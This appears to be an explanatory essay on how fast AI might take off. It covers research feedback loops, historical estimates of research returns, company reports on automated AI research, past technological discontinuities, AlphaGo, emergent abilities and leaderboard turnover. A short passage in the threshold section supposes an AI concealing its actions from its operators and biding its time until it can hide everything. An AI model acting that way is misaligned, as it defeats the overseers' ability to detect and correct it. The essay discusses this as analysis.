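He considers it quite plausible that progress will go through four phases. At first it continues at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, each new generation of AI takes less time to develop, and growth accelerates. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit. That limit might come from its hardware, its design or its training data, and could be well below the best intelligence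 that is physically possible.

On this path, progress accelerates sharply for a period but has no discontinuity, though it could still look like a jump from outside. If a company develops three generations of models internally between public releases, its customers see the combined gain as one large step. On safety, Ord argues that larger gains per release would leave society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

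### Work that is hard to check

A company can test quickly and cheaply whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it is much harder to test whether a model has become better at running a business. Reed (May 2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this difference would prevent automated AI research from producing superintelligence quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated data centre of automated AI researchers to raise its benchmark scores greatly without improving nearly as much at anything else.

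Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at whatever it can practise. Models are good at programming partly because the internet is full of programs, so their training data contains the work itself. For most other jobs, the data contains only descriptions and advice. More efficient learning would not help much where the relevant data does not exist. Reed thinks simulation would not help much either, because some of the information exists only once real customers or opponents respond to what the AI does. Even in programming, software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one of the SWE-bench tests.

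Reed admits that part of this is a guess, but the distinction he draws also appears in the formal models. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop can accelerate even if only the narrow abilities feed back into research, so software could improve faster and faster while broad ability lagged. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at work that no program can score.

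Narrow progress might still lead to general progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from very little data, which would then help it on all kinds of tasks. Reed answers this kind of objection by arguing that nobody can tell good general learning methods from bad ones without testing them on varied real problems. Existing data cannot settle the question because no company has yet fully automated its research. If Reed is right, AI would need to be widely deployed before it became superintelligent, so the economy would have time to change first, as in a gradual takeoff.

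### Estimates from past progress

Researchers can estimate *r*, which is λ/β, from history. If software efficiency (*A*) has grown at a steady rate, *R*^λ · *A*^(−β) must have stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of research input (*R*) must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. This means *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input. If a field doubles its efficiency each time it doubles its research input, *r* is 1.

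The research organisation Forethought has published two of the best-known estimates of *r*. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared efficiency gains with the growth of research in several fields and put *r* between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision. Epoch published estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. Tadepalli collected these figures and added his own.

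| Source | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

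Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The Forethought papers also assume that AI has already completely automated AI research. Their estimates of *r* concern what would happen after that, and don't indicate how soon full automation will come.

Tadepalli tried to avoid this assumption. He also objects that the standard equation lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do per unit of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. Each has its own version of *r*, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks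 left to people delay the rest, and if only capability does, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli combined four earlier estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of about 2.5 times a year. The staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4 times a year, and the ratio of the logarithms of the two rates is 1.07. For capability, he used METR's time horizons. He assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, and that tasks become rarer as they get longer at the same rate in AI research as in METR's task collection. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people, and the capability ratio is 3.45.

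The second assumption is questionable because METR chose its tasks to test AI rather than to represent a laboratory's work. But Tadepalli allowed for a wide range of rates, and even the lowest gives a ratio of about 1.4 if his other inputs stay the same, so the main doubt is about efficiency.

He then drew random values for all six of his inputs 200,000 times, from ranges that reflect the published evidence. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, which in his model means a software intelligence explosion. In 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on ranges that he had to choose using noisy data from different periods, and his model leaves out computing power for experiments. The model also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human, which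 could make an explosion more likely.

The growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than the other five inputs together. Tadepalli's four sources for it disagree widely:

| Basis | Efficiency gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| Computing power to train language models | 2.7× | 1.2 |
| Computing power to train vision models | 2.5× | 1.1 |
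| Language models, gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.1 |

The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain of almost 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on the scale of training. AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips might therefore make much less progress than the historical record suggests. This is a serious problem for the other estimates, because nearly all of them come from decades when computing power was growing enormously.

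### Is the current loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the current loop, in which people still do much of the work, could sustain an acceleration by itself. They measure capability with the ECI. In Epoch's data, doubling training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They estimate from past growth that doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort. The loop is therefore self-sustaining only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort in return, an increase of about 15% per point.

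One estimate of the current loop's strength uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is slightly more than half the threshold rate, at which the same 16 points would have made research about twelve times as productive.

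Cunningham and colleagues believe the engineers' figure is probably too high, and that research effort rises less than engineers' productivity because research also needs computing power. Both would make the loop weaker than 9%. But they also believe the return on each additional point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the latest models add. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it is getting stronger and could still lead to self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

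The METR note describes this calibration as "very loose", and the result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency is assumed to grow. The calculation assumes that it triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Ho of tenfold a year. At that rate, the threshold drops from 15% per point to about 7%, which the loop already exceeds.

Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he stresses that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from how much AI helps. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those figures replace the fourfold gain in the Cunningham calculation, the loop falls short by a factor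 of about 3.5 to 7, which overlaps with Naam's range.

Naam is also doubtful about replacing a few researchers with a huge number of AI agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues from experiments that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps less and less on harder ones, and may eventually add nothing. In Jones's equation, this means a low λ. He acknowledges that there are few experiments so far.

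The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about AI's persistence. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 were producing major results three years later by working through many promising ideas. The comparison fits the parts of AI research that consist of many small, checkable attempts, but fits less well where each attempt is a training run that takes months.

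Analyses that hold the amount of hardware fixed also leave out the effect of revenue. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Davidson and colleagues showed in 2026 how to combine such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues apply that method to AI. In the simplest case, the strengths of the loops add. If the software loop has 0.6 of the strength needed to sustain an acceleration and the revenue loop has 0.5, neither would be enough alone, but their total of 1.1 would be. The revenue loop is slower because companies have to build the data centres first.

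### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. They collect and score these figures themselves, and both have a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead.

Anthropic's index is the most detailed. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by the time its staff spend on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. Anthropic reports that the share of this work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise. If "leading" a task means being able to do it without people, Tadepalli's formula implies that this automation would multiply research output by at most 1.35 to 2.2, depending on σ.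 The true gain could be higher, because Claude also helps people with the other 74%.

Other figures from Anthropic are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. A comparison of how people and Claude chose to continue a piece of research is a better guide to research judgement. Claude's 2025 models made better decisions than the human half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

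In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The programmer Willison (2026) thinks the company's data show that coding agents took off there during the year. But in October the company's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the intern evidently fails often.

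Unlike these figures, the two estimates of Anthropic's speed-up described earlier, the company's own and METR's, measure whether AI progress itself has sped up. Both are below a sustained twofold acceleration, though METR's only narrowly. A few days before METR published its estimate, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity.

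METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Sceptics point out that Anthropic's total spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Both can be true, since a company can use the extra computing power for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, rather than for larger training runs. In that case, AI may be doing more of the research mainly because Anthropic is paying for much more of it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further gain costs more, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

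The METR assessment changed several forecasts. Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, and thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also updated its timelines. thezvi agrees with the direction of these updates but thinks people should have made them months earlier, when the companies published their own figures. He thinks AI that can fully automate AI research has a somewhat less than even chance of arriving in 2027.

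A doubling of the pace could be the early stage of a self-sustaining loop, or it could come from a loop that is about to fade. Suppose that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so that *r* is below 1, and that AI tools multiply research input by five and then add nothing more. The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 1.9, which happens to match METR's estimate. Then the remaining ideas get harder to find, and by the time software efficiency has quadrupled, growth is slightly slower than before the tools arrived. If efficiency had been tripling every year before then, this would take about a year. Real companies keep adding staff and chips, so the fading would take longer and be harder to spot.

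## Sudden jumps from new ideas, and how often technology has made them

The research loop can make a curve very steep, but it doesn't make it jump. People who expect a jump usually think it would come instead from AI crossing a threshold past which a small improvement has a huge effect, or from somebody finding a new method far better than the existing ones.

### Thresholds

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, built at the University of Chicago. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits each split causes. Yudkowsky used the example in an argument with Christiano about whether AI that is mediocre at improving itself must come well before AI that is great at it. He said that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce completely different behaviour. Over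 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its size, while a factor of 1.001 makes it about 22,000 times as large. He added that an almost working reactor existed only an hour before the working one.

The length of each round, which Ord calls the generation time, also matters. In a reactor, a round takes a fraction of a second. If each round took a month, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. A self-improving AI would therefore need a factor well above 1, or rounds much shorter than a month, to take off suddenly.

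Yudkowsky similarly argues that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but those prototypes didn't fly at a fifth of its speed. A threshold can also depend on an AI's circumstances. An AI that could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators would avoid doing anything suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly more capable AI might be able to hide everything, and it would then have no such reason to wait.

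He gives most weight to the arrival of humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery but less than 10% of humans' impact on their environment. Evolution can add only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change must have made brains useful for a huge range of new tasks at once, from metallurgy to nuclear physics. He concludes that such changes are possible, and that AI developers could come across one too.

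Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so an easy improvement in that ability could go unused for millions of years. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful and would use such an improvement as soon as it was available. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would have done so years earlier. Yudkowsky objected that a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't show that engineering will be smooth. Alexander ended up giving the chimpanzee example little weight. It shows that a general ability can appear quickly by evolution's standards, but it is little help in estimating how likely this is when thousands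 of people are looking for such an ability.

### A new method from outside the field

A reader who commented on the 2021 debate raised a different possibility, in which a small group invents a new approach to AI, which he called Technology X, that works far better than anything before it. Christiano expects smooth progress in crowded fields because many people are looking for improvements and quickly find the easy ones. A defender of this view could say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X wasn't, so the jump fits the theory. The Wright brothers' success raises the same problem, because few people were working on heavier-than-air flight but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships.

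Another commenter suggested that averaging explains this, because progress in a narrow field is jumpy and the jumps average out across a broad one. The first reader agreed in part, but pointed out that a few inventions have far more impact than the rest, so the average can still jump. He also doubted that economic history could settle the matter. He gave the example of a particle collider that might destroy the world, where knowing its cost as a share of world output would not help anyone predict whether it would.

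Christiano replied that Technology X could appear in any field, so if it often caused jumps, the history of solar panels, rockets and semiconductors should be full of them. In his view, a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field nobody may notice it until it overtakes the old one, but in a big field it attracts a lot of money well before then. People can therefore follow the smooth progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will pull ahead. He gave deep learning as an example. At the time he thought it was useless for almost every task, but expected it to overtake people and other software at many important ones fairly soon.

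In the made-up example below, an old method starts at 100 and improves by 10% a year, while a new one starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Old method | New method | Best available | Best available if the new method is unusable before year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 146 | 16 | 146 | 146 |
| 7 | 195 | 128 | 195 | 195 |
| 8 | 214 | 256 | 256 | 214 |
| 9 | 236 | 512 | 512 | 236 |
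| 10 | 259 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

If people can use the new method from the beginning, the best available performance starts improving faster around year 8 but never jumps. If they can't use it until year 10, performance more than quadruples in a single year, even though both methods improve smoothly throughout.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in this way. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but couldn't fly far enough to make the crossing. By 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping, aeroplanes had become much faster, and this one averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The first intercontinental missile caused another jump in 1957. An unpowered missile has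 to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so any missile with the necessary range was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who had followed progress in rockets separately could plausibly have predicted this.

People following the right method could therefore have years of warning before a jump in AI, while everyone else would have none. Secrecy reduces the warning further. Christiano acknowledged that a private project might put twenty person-years into a method before announcing it, but he thought such surprises were becoming rarer as the field grew.

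Other commenters challenged Christiano with the example of cars replacing horses. People had bred horses for speed for thousands of years, they said, and an investor who extrapolated that progress would have missed the car. Christiano replied that there had been plenty of bad cars before there were good ones. One commenter answered that a period of bad cars could make the change more abrupt, because few people invest in a method while it is worse and many switch once it is better. The disagreement is mostly about how soon investors notice an alternative that is promising but still inferior.

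The transformer, the design behind modern language models and one of Yudkowsky's examples of key insights, also built on earlier work. Its central mechanism, attention, had appeared three years earlier and was already important in machine translation. Some researchers still expect a new approach to be necessary, including Steven Byrnes, who doesn't consider language models an early form of AGI. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but unlikely within five. He gave the kind of abrupt takeoff Yudkowsky imagines perhaps a 10–20% chance.

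### How often technology has jumped

To find out how common jumps have been, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. The researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched for images of graphs with abrupt changes, according to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They then looked for historical data on related measures, and dropped many suggestions for lack of data.

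The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departed from an established trend.

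AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, and twelve (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
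| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
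| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The researchers suggest treating the 32% as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, because they went looking for jumps. The post *a prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count, in which 12 of 50 technologies (24%) had a "big" discontinuity. It also gives a figure of 8%, which assumes that only a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

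Such figures also cover a technology's whole recorded history. In AI Impacts' data, the average trend had a large, robust jump about once every thousand years. The sudden-takeoff view requires a jump around the time AI reaches human level, which is much less likely than a jump at some point in its history. But the few jumps that did happen were important, accounting for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. Christiano, a gradualist, had guessed about 10% on a logarithmic scale for algorithmic problems that people care about, which is not far from the 16% in the data.

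Many of the jumps were in things that nobody was trying very hard to improve. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with an earlier record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress per trend in product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 per trend in everything else. This fits Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzee example. It also suggests that a jump on an AI benchmark is more likely than a jump in the overall value of AI.

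Nuclear weapons are the most awkward case for him, because governments had cared about explosives for centuries. Over roughly a thousand years, conventional explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT for the same weight. Grace mentions several possible reasons for the jump, including new physics, a massive investment and the need for a critical mass of material. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks people overstate the role of the new physics, because the builders also had to greatly expand the production of uranium and plutonium. Another commenter says people who make this kind of argument choose the time window and the measure to suit a story.

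The choice of measure matters. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published a conversation held a week after their first, in which Yudkowsky complained that anyone could make nuclear weapons look like business as usual by measuring destruction against the whole industry's spending. Christiano said the bomb was further along the spectrum toward sudden change than almost any other technology, but still far short of what Yudkowsky expects from AI.

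The *Great Eastern* also shows that the measured size of a jump depends on the curve used to describe earlier growth. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warship size had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only about 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

New methods often changed the pace of progress as well. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one relatively sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and it rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the discoveries of the late 1980s. If AI behaves in the same way, a jump would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

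Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. One was the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was image recognition, where AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But ten years is a very high threshold for AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about a billionfold in ten years. A one-year jump would multiply it by eight, which could matter enormously, but AI Impacts wouldn't have counted it.

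### An ancient precedent in world output

AI Impacts also tested Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff against world output. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for cases in which output doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years. Christiano had described a takeoff this abrupt as beyond any plausible historical precedent.

They found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It had also doubled in the 6,000 years before that, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. When a commenter pointed this out, Christiano agreed he had been wrong. He now compares his threshold to the agricultural revolution sped up about 10,000 times.

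He also expects better data to make the early accelerations look less sharp. The commenter said the figures were mostly population estimates, combined with an assumption that output per person was roughly constant. Even so, the figures remove one reason for confidence in a slow takeoff, because the economy seems to have failed Christiano's test before, when people found a fundamentally new way of producing food.

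### AlphaGo

Yudkowsky's main example from AI is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He argued that it broke the trend in Go even though it added little to earlier AI. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and tried to measure it.

Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the number of extra moves a weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. Christiano estimated that the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, which was close to the trend. He attributed about one of those stones to more computing power. DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, gained about eight more stones, and he at first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend.

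Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight, and asked about Elo, the usual rating for Go and chess players. Christiano answered that the stones he used to measure strength were already Elo differences in another unit, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. But when he redid the calculation in Elo, the jump got bigger. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate the gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and a flaw in how DeepMind estimated ratings, he lowered this to about ten years.

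That would put AlphaZero at AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Alexander also considers AlphaGo a real discontinuity. Christiano attributes the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before, which let a large, well-funded team overtake decades of work by individual programmers. Such a jump should be much harder in a field where companies already spend as much as they can. Christiano and colleagues came to describe the disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". Yudkowsky expects AGI to arrive like an invention, while Christiano expects even a new invention to become an industry before it has a large effect.

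AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that AI can improve suddenly in a neglected field. It's weaker evidence that AI can improve suddenly at most human work, because companies have much more reason to pursue that.

### Emergent abilities

For a few years, the best-known evidence of jumps came from language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

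Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A score that counts only perfect answers therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, while a score that gives credit for each digit rises steadily. When the three researchers switched to scores that gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

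Later work found this explanation incomplete. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by training loss rather than size. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level and then started to improve, even on continuous scores. The loss fell smoothly throughout. So changing the scoring does not remove every threshold, but these thresholds marked the start of improvement, not a leap from useless to excellent.

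A smoother score is better for forecasting, but the sharper one still matters because it may be closer to the practical effect. For example, a model that gets 70% of the digits right is nearly useless to someone who needs a correct ten-digit number.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the index in 2026

Scores on one recent benchmark have risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Over the same six months, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its usual rate of about 14 points a year.

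Whether Astra's score was a discontinuity depends on the scale. The best score rose by about 30 percentage points in the four months to July, and by 32 points in the next six weeks. Astra was about three months ahead of trend by AI Impacts' method, with a straight line through the first two scores. But percentages tend to rise slowly near zero and near 100, so forecasters often use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale, the score rose by about 1.1 a month until July and about 1.0 a month afterwards, so Astra was almost exactly on trend.

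The rise was still much faster than the index alone would suggest. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI puzzles, going from 0.5% to 62.7% would take a gain of about 27 index points under Epoch's formula, or nearly two years of progress. Either this benchmark is far more sensitive to general capability, or the models improved especially quickly at this kind of task. Developers may also have worked on the benchmark directly once it was public.

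The software around the model also affects its score. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with a setup that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. That 37-point difference is larger than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra.

Because the index combines dozens of benchmarks, it can stay on trend while one ability goes from almost nothing to near mastery. One such jump might be enough for a sudden takeoff if that ability were the last thing AI lacked to do research without people. Its effect could be much larger than its share of the work would suggest, because people would no longer limit the pace of research.

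## The argument that rankings of intermediate models do not matter

In an online exchange in 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that they cared about different things. Yudkowsky was interested in whether a technology such as machine translation would suddenly start to work in new areas, while Christiano was interested in whether profits would jump, which Yudkowsky said he would "shrug about (until the world ends)". Yudkowsky also said he cared much less than Christiano about how much money people invested in the chip maker Intel, and hadn't really tried to become an expert on it.

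He was talking about economic measures rather than model rankings, and in the same exchange he was willing to forecast how well AI would do at mathematics. But the remark resembles a broader argument that some people draw from the sudden-takeoff view:

1. AI will become superintelligent in one sudden step, much larger than any gap between the models that came before it.
2. Whoever takes that step will be far ahead of everyone else, however close the competition was beforehand.
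3. The order of the earlier models doesn't show who will take the step or when, and doesn't affect what happens afterwards.
4. So it doesn't matter which of the earlier models is ahead.

Christiano, who rejects the sudden view, has summarised it in terms similar to premises 1 and 2. In a passage he discussed with Yudkowsky, he wrote that on this view weaker systems may have significant effects but "are nothing compared to the 'real' AGI", and that whoever builds AGI gains a decisive advantage. Premise 3 is the weak point, because it doesn't follow from the other two. If whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive advantage, even a small lead at the end decides who gets it.

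People who accept the conclusion can also mean different things by it. They may mean that current rankings don't predict who will reach superintelligence, or when. They may mean that intermediate models, which companies will release between now and the sudden step, don't change the outcome. Or they may mean that attention to these models is wasted. One of these can be true without the others. For example, first place could pass between companies more or less at random while the models did the research that led to the step.

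### Who holds these views

Steven Byrnes comes closest to making all three claims. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of algorithm that learns more like the brain and will become superintelligent. He guesses that getting from a version that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. The work would also need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once the method was known. He therefore considers today's curves relating computing power to performance "just irrelevant".

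Byrnes also considers whether language models will discover the new method themselves. He doesn't expect this, because he sees them as research aids like Google or a programming library. But even if it happened, he writes, "I'm just not sure I even care". He wants to study the world after the change, and regards the world before it as a lesser problem that most other safety researchers are already working on.

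Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, also thinks something is missing from current methods. He told Patel in November 2025 that they "will go some distance and then peter out". He said the companies using them might earn enormous revenues and still look very similar to each other. He expected that within 5 to 20 years there would be a system that learns as well as a person, but said nobody yet knew how to build it.

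Liron Shapira (2026), who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, thinks superintelligence will probably cause human extinction. When an opponent in a live debate brought up the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, Shapira said he wanted to "step out of the frame of psychoanalyzing the Claude of today", because the present state of AI is not the end state. He also wasn't very interested in arguing about forecasts that differ by a few years.

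None of these remarks is about leaderboards, and none dismisses all attention to current models as a waste of time. Byrnes even wishes the people who study current models good luck. The irrelevance argument extends these views to a question they mostly did not address.

### What first place predicts

The top-ranked model changes so often that it is a poor guide to who will lead in a few years. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. Epoch AI calculated that the median leader in that period stayed in first place for about seven weeks, and none stayed there for 100 days. If the sudden step were three years away and this pace continued, more than 20 other models would lead before then. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that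 the jumps from one leader to the next now come faster but are smaller.

Release dates alone can produce this kind of turnover. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate and each releases a model every four months, with their releases two months apart. The lead switches every two months, even though neither company's research is ever ahead.

Small leads are also hard to measure. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Epoch's index with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A later version of Epoch's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, a gap equal to about a week of progress at the recent rate. The confidence interval for each score is 11 to 12 points wide, or about nine months of progress.

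Noise doesn't explain all of the turnover. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, but estimates that counting only statistically significant increases would make several leads last moderately longer. It also finds that recalculating the index rarely changes the rankings much. But the leader still depends on the index. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, while Epoch ranked them the other way round.

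The leading company changes less often than the leading model, because many new leaders replace a model from the same company, as GPT-5 Pro did with GPT-5. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led from December 2025 until at least June 2026 with four successive models. Epoch also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Knowing which model leads this month therefore adds almost nothing for someone who expects superintelligence to come from better language models, though they can use the rankings to predict with some confidence which country will build it, and with much less confidence which company will.

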